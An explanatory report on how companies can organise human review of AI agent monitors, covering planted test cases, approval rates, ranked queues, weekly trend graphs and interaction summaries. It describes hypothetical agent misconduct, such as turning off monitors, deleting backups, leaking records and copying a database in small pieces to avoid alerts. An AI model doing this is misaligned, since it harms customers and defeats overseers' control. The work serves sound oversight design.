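Many airport checkpoints partly remedy this problem with software that occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds as if the threat were real and then learns that it was a test. These tests give screeners practice with things they would otherwise almost never see, and let the airport measure how many they miss.

Laboratory work suggests that short bursts of practice may help people detect rare events. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that after a short period with many targets and immediate feedback, people kept a better threshold when targets became rare again. Several other methods they tried failed to stop people missing rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested burst practice with 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained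 one than when 5% or fewer did, and they detected rare threats better after the burst than before it. Everyone took the tests in the same order, so part of this gain could be ordinary practice. The final test directly followed the burst, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Test cases would take an AI company fairly little time to review. The company would have to insert about 102 among the 1,009 cases to raise the share of harmful cases at the loose setting from 0.9% to 10%, which would add eight and a half hours to the 84 hours of review. If reviewers missed 30 of 100 test cases, the company would also know their miss rate to within about nine percentage points. It couldn't learn this from the nine real cases, because it wouldn't know about the ones that both the monitor and the reviewers got wrong.

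The tests must look like real alerts. If reviewers can recognise an invented case by its style, they will learn to spot invented cases rather than real incidents. Recorded incidents are more convincing, but they are scarce and reviewers will remember them. Bainbridge warned that staged faults can make operators distrust the system. Revealing each test promptly, as airports do, at least prevents a reviewer from counting it as a false alarm. Where an unresolved alert stops an AI system, the software would also have to reveal the test before anyone paused real work.

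Conklin and colleagues suggest another kind of insertion, in which the operator must periodically review a case that the system would otherwise handle alone. This helps check the automation and keeps the operator used to reading cases. But when harm is rare, almost every such case will be harmless, so the operator gets little practice in recognising harm and has even more reason not to expect it.

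### When users approve an agent's requests

The most common human check on AI agents is much simpler than any of these systems. A coding agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user clicks to approve or refuse. The user is then a supervisor and each request is an alarm, but the requested action is nearly always harmless.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, and gave this as a reason to let software make more of the decisions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem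 to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, but it works only for mistakes they notice in time and can undo. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

The 93% approval rate could come from very careful review as well as from approving without thinking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and two users each approve 93%. The careful user refuses the five harmful requests and another 65 that are harmless but unwanted, such as an edit to the wrong file. The careless user refuses 70 at random and lets through four or five of the harmful ones. A company could tell the two apart by inserting harmful requests that the software would block anyway and counting how many each user approves.

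## Alerts, ranked lists or trends for people who oversee AI monitors

A company that knows how many cases its reviewers can handle must still decide how to show them those cases. Suppose an AI monitor gives every session of the company's coding agents a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The company could send reviewers an alert for each session that scores above 90. It could sort the sessions by score and have reviewers work down the list. Or it could plot the weekly share of sessions scoring above 90 as a trend.

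An alert can bring in a person within minutes when an agent deletes a customer's backups, an event that would hardly move a weekly graph. The graph shows gradual changes, such as agents skipping tests in 4% of sessions instead of 2%, even when no single session looks alarming. A ranked list helps when there are more suspicious sessions than anyone can read, because reviewers see the most suspicious ones first.

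### Too many alerts about disease data

The most detailed evidence on ranked lists comes from public health. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University stopped using alerts. Delphi collects figures such as cases and hospital admissions for US officials, forecasters and journalists, and receives up to 5 million data points a day. Its reviewers check the data for outbreaks and errors. A jump in one county's admissions might come from an outbreak or from a new rule about how hospitals count admissions.

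Delphi's first system predicted each value and raised an alert when the real value was too far from the prediction. Joshi (2024), in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring*, explains that flagging only 1% of the data produced more than 10,000 alerts. The group tried a threshold of 0.01%, but most data series had only a few hundred past values, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 reading looks like. Using a single rule for every series also missed important events, and combining alerts by type of data hid others.

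The reviewers received thousands of alerts a day, so they stopped using them and went back to looking through graphs on a dashboard, guided by intuition and the news. They missed events, especially in smaller regions and in data that the dashboard did not show first. Other health agencies had the same problem. According to *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019), a US national system produced about 35,000 alerts a week, and practitioners often ignored them altogether.

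When none of the alerts was interesting, Delphi's reviewers also couldn't tell whether nothing unusual was happening in the country or somebody had set the thresholds badly.

### How the ranking works

*Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that replaced the alerts. The software first gives each reading a surprise score. It predicts the reading from the days around it, then divides the prediction error by the usual size of errors in the same series.

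These scores alone don't rank the readings usefully. A series has at most about 300 days of history, so roughly one reading in 300 will be the most surprising in its series by chance. With 3.5 million readings a day, about 11,700 would tie for first place. Older methods left 14,000 to 20,000 readings tied at the top.

The new method therefore compares each score with extreme scores from across the country. It uses 369 groups of related regions, such as the counties in one state, and takes the highest score in each group on each of the 28 surrounding days, which gives 10,332 values. A reading's rank depends on the share of these values it exceeds, so it reaches the top only if it stands out against the most surprising readings of recent weeks. With this method, about 21 readings a day tied for first place.

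The 2023 version also raised the score for places with more people, using the logarithm of the population. A county of 10,000 people therefore needs a reading 1.5 times as surprising as a county of a million to get the same score. Delphi's users had worried that small places would be overlooked, though the weighting may be reasonable because an outbreak in the larger county could affect more people.

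### What the ranked list changed

Delphi's experts began using the ranking in April 2023 and reviewed the top 20 to 25 readings each day. They found events worth investigating 9.1 times as fast as volunteers who had searched the data without any detection method. In a separate exercise, 17 experts ranked a small selection of readings, and their order agreed fairly well with the software's.

In a one-week comparison, the reviewers also checked ten readings chosen at random from the thousands that an older method had tied for first place, then the top ten from the new ranking. They found about four times as many events worth investigating with the new ranking.

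The team then built a fuller system and evaluated it over three months of daily use by three reviewers. Reviewers could open each row of the ranked list to see a graph of the reading's history and compare it with neighbouring regions. During the evaluation, the team added filters, then a map and panels showing where high scores were concentrated, and finally a display of how each score had changed as the data were revised.

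Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had with the dashboard, and five times as fast as with an earlier, bare version of the ranked list. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They also linked events into larger patterns, such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico. They had recorded no such patterns with the dashboard and two with the bare list.

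Joshi, Gormley and colleagues present the 54-fold gain as an improvement over alert-based methods, but they measured it against manual inspection, which reviewers adopted after giving up on alerts. The fourfold difference in the one-week test is closer to a comparison with alerts, because a person with 14,000 equally urgent alerts can only choose among them arbitrarily.

Even the comparison with the dashboard is rough. The study had three reviewers and no control group, so practice or a busier disease season could explain part of the gain. The reviewers decided for themselves what counted as an event, and nobody had a complete list of real events to show what they missed. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the study, acknowledges that reviewers misjudged few events but never saw many others. For about 14% of the events, the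 software had picked a reading near the right one, which the reviewer then had to find.

### A ranked queue for AI cases

The same idea could work for an AI monitor. In the earlier example of a million sessions with ten harmful ones, the 100 highest-scoring sessions would include seven or eight of the ten, assuming the monitor is as sensitive as before. Reviewing all 100 at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours.

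A threshold could select the same 100 sessions, so a fixed queue helps only when the traffic changes. If the company runs two million sessions, 20 of them harmful, the threshold sends reviewers 200 cases and they may fall behind. A queue of 100 keeps their workload constant and still includes about 14 of the harmful sessions, compared with 15 for the threshold. But a fixed queue is much worse when the number of harmful sessions surges, because if 500 are harmful, reviewers can see at most 100 of them.

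Delphi's reviewers could stop at any point, and Joshi and colleagues note that several dull rows may lead a person to stop early. This was fairly safe at Delphi, where reviewers marked about six of the top 20 to 25 readings each day. If those were spread evenly, ten dull rows in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. In the AI queue, only about 8% of cases are harmful, so ten harmless cases in a row would occur 43% of the time. The company should therefore decide in advance how many cases its reviewers will read.

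The company must also decide what to rank by. Delphi ranks readings by how unusual they are, which would work badly for common misbehaviour. If agents evaded monitoring every day for a month, evasion would no longer stand out from recent cases, although it would be just as serious. The company could instead multiply the chance that a flag is correct by how much harm the act would do. If it considers leaking customer records 100 times as bad as skipping a test, a 30% chance of a leak ranks far above a 90% chance of a skipped test. But someone has to choose these weights, and a type of harm that nobody thought of will have no weight, so it makes sense to reserve a few places on the list for sessions that are merely unusual.

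One badly configured agent could also fill all 100 places with the same mistake. The software can group these and show one example with a count of the others, but Delphi's experience with combined alerts suggests that reviewers should be able to open the group.

### Single cases and the whole system

A reviewer who judges queued cases one at a time may not notice that the monitor itself is changing. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch combined data over days or weeks. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts.

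One of their examples is an AI system that looks for bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist who sees that the system is wrong about a patient can override it for that patient. Senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly to review how often the system raises alerts, where overrides cluster, and whether its performance has drifted. They also investigate after an incident or a software update. They can have the system retrained, change how it displays alerts, or suspend it, so their decisions affect future patients too.

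Combined data can reveal a change too small for any individual to notice. Suppose five reviewers each judge 20 flagged AI sessions a week and usually overrule the monitor on four. After an update, each overrules it on seven. One reviewer could put three extra cases down to chance, but the team's total has risen from 20 to 35 out of 100. Chance would rarely produce such a large rise, so somebody should look at the update.

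Gaube and colleagues point out that averages can also hide errors. For instance, an average can hide that the monitor has become worse for one type of agent if it has become better for all the others. Staff can also come to accept a persistent problem as normal, or assume somebody else is dealing with it.

The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and its authors applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This helped them find unclear responsibilities, but the cases were not experiments and don't show that an organisation with a separate systemic layer catches more failures.

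### Summaries of many interactions

A graph can show changes only in things somebody has chosen to count, while a written summary can describe patterns nobody has counted. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used such summaries after it released a version of its AI model Claude that could operate a computer.

Their example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A single request looks the same either way, but hundreds from the same user may make the purpose obvious.

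The software first uses a language model to summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens (pieces of text), covering what the user wanted and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report suggests misuse, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other ones.

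Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The model can also flag kinds of harm that its instructions don't mention, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from tests by people known to be probing the system, the worst misuse the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups interactions from many users to show broad patterns of use.

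If 2% of summaries leave out something important, a report on 300 interactions will draw on about six such summaries. The omissions hardly affect the detection of a click farm, since the other 294 summaries show the same pattern, but they could easily hide a single harmful act. The figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than today's models, so current summaries may well be better.

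Anthropic had no comparable figures for the second-stage reports. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable in practice, but reviewers checked the original interactions only after agreeing that a report looked suspicious. This check can reveal false alarms but would miss harmful users whose reports looked innocent. To find those users, reviewers would also have to check some users the software had cleared, which raises privacy concerns.

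### What a quiet queue can mean

If a monitor normally flags 400 sessions a week, the count will often vary by up to 40 in either direction by chance, so a single severe act will not be visible in the trend.

A falling count is harder to interpret than a rising one. Suppose weekly flags drop from 400 to 280 while the agents do the same amount of work. The agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more. Two other measurements help narrow down the cause: the share of sessions the monitor reads, and the share of recorded incidents it catches when the company replays them.

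| Possible cause of the fall | Share of sessions read | Share of recorded incidents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agents behave better | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Some sessions no longer reach the monitor | Falls | Unchanged |
| An update makes the monitor less sensitive | Unchanged | Falls |
| Agents misbehave in a new way that the monitor can't recognise | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The company has to count sessions independently of the monitor, for instance from computing bills, because the monitor can't count sessions that never reach it. This is a practical concern, since *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps that outside testers reported in a developer's monitoring in October 2026.

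The table can't separate good behaviour from unrecognised misbehaviour, so somebody also has to search for new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and with adversarial audits, which try to expose bad behaviour. If such searches also find nothing, having few or no alerts in the queue is better evidence that the agents are behaving well.

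### A combined design

A company that runs a million agent sessions a week and can spare a little over eight hours for routine review could combine immediate alerts, a queue of 100 cases and a set of weekly graphs.

The alerts would cover a short list of severe acts, such as turning off the monitor, deleting backups or sending customer records outside the company. Each act would have a response decided in advance, such as pausing the agent and calling the person on duty. The company would also need to check these acts before the agent carries them out, because a later alert can limit the damage but can't prevent the act. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's system reviewed sessions after they had ended.

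The 100 places in the weekly queue could be divided as follows:

- 75 for the sessions with the highest expected harm
- 10 for the most unusual of the remaining sessions
- 5 for sessions that narrowly missed the queue
- 10 for test cases with known answers

The five near misses show whether the queue is long enough. If reviewers often find harm in them, there is probably more harm further down the list, and the company needs more reviewers or a better monitor. Five cases a week are too few for a firm conclusion, but after ten weeks there will be 50.

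The graphs would show the rate of flags, the share of flagged cases that reviewers judge harmful, the monitor's results on test cases, and the share of sessions it reads. Someone with the authority to change the monitor should look at them every week. A sudden drop in the share of sessions read shouldn't wait for the weekly review, so it needs its own alert.

Reviewers' results on ten test cases will vary a lot from week to week. A team that catches 90% of harmful cases in the long run will catch seven or fewer out of ten in about 7% of weeks. One bad week will often be due to chance, so a manager should combine about ten weeks of results before reacting. The monitor is much easier to test because no person has to read the cases. With 1,000 recorded incidents a week, the company could measure a 90% catch rate to within about two percentage points.

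Suppose an agent copies a few lines of a private database into its notes in each session. No alert sounds, because each copy is small. One session reaches the review queue, and the reviewer reasonably judges it harmless. After a month, a summary of the agent's sessions shows that it has copied most of the database. The company can then add a rule that counts the total copied across sessions and alerts someone well before an agent has copied that much.

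### Which parts people have tested

Alerts have by far the longest record, but it comes from pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators, not from people who respond to alerts about AI agents. Airport screeners have worked with inserted test cases for years. Delphi's reviewers used a ranked list in their real work, but they were looking for odd health data rather than misbehaviour by a system that might try to hide it. They could also stop when they wanted, so the study did not test a queue of fixed size.

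Anthropic's reviewers also used summaries in real work, but Sumers and colleagues did not compare these reviewers with others who had only the original interactions. The weekly graphs have the least evidence behind them. Delphi's map and panels are the closest equivalent, and reviewers linked more events after the team added them. But those displays helped reviewers find events in the data, whereas the weekly graphs are meant to show whether the monitor and its reviewers are still working.

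Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. A company could start by recording a month of its monitor's output, planting some harmful sessions in it, and giving it to separate groups of reviewers as alerts, a ranked queue or the combined design. If every group had the same amount of time, the number of planted sessions each one found would show which design works best. The month should also include a week in which part of the monitor stops working, to see which groups notice.
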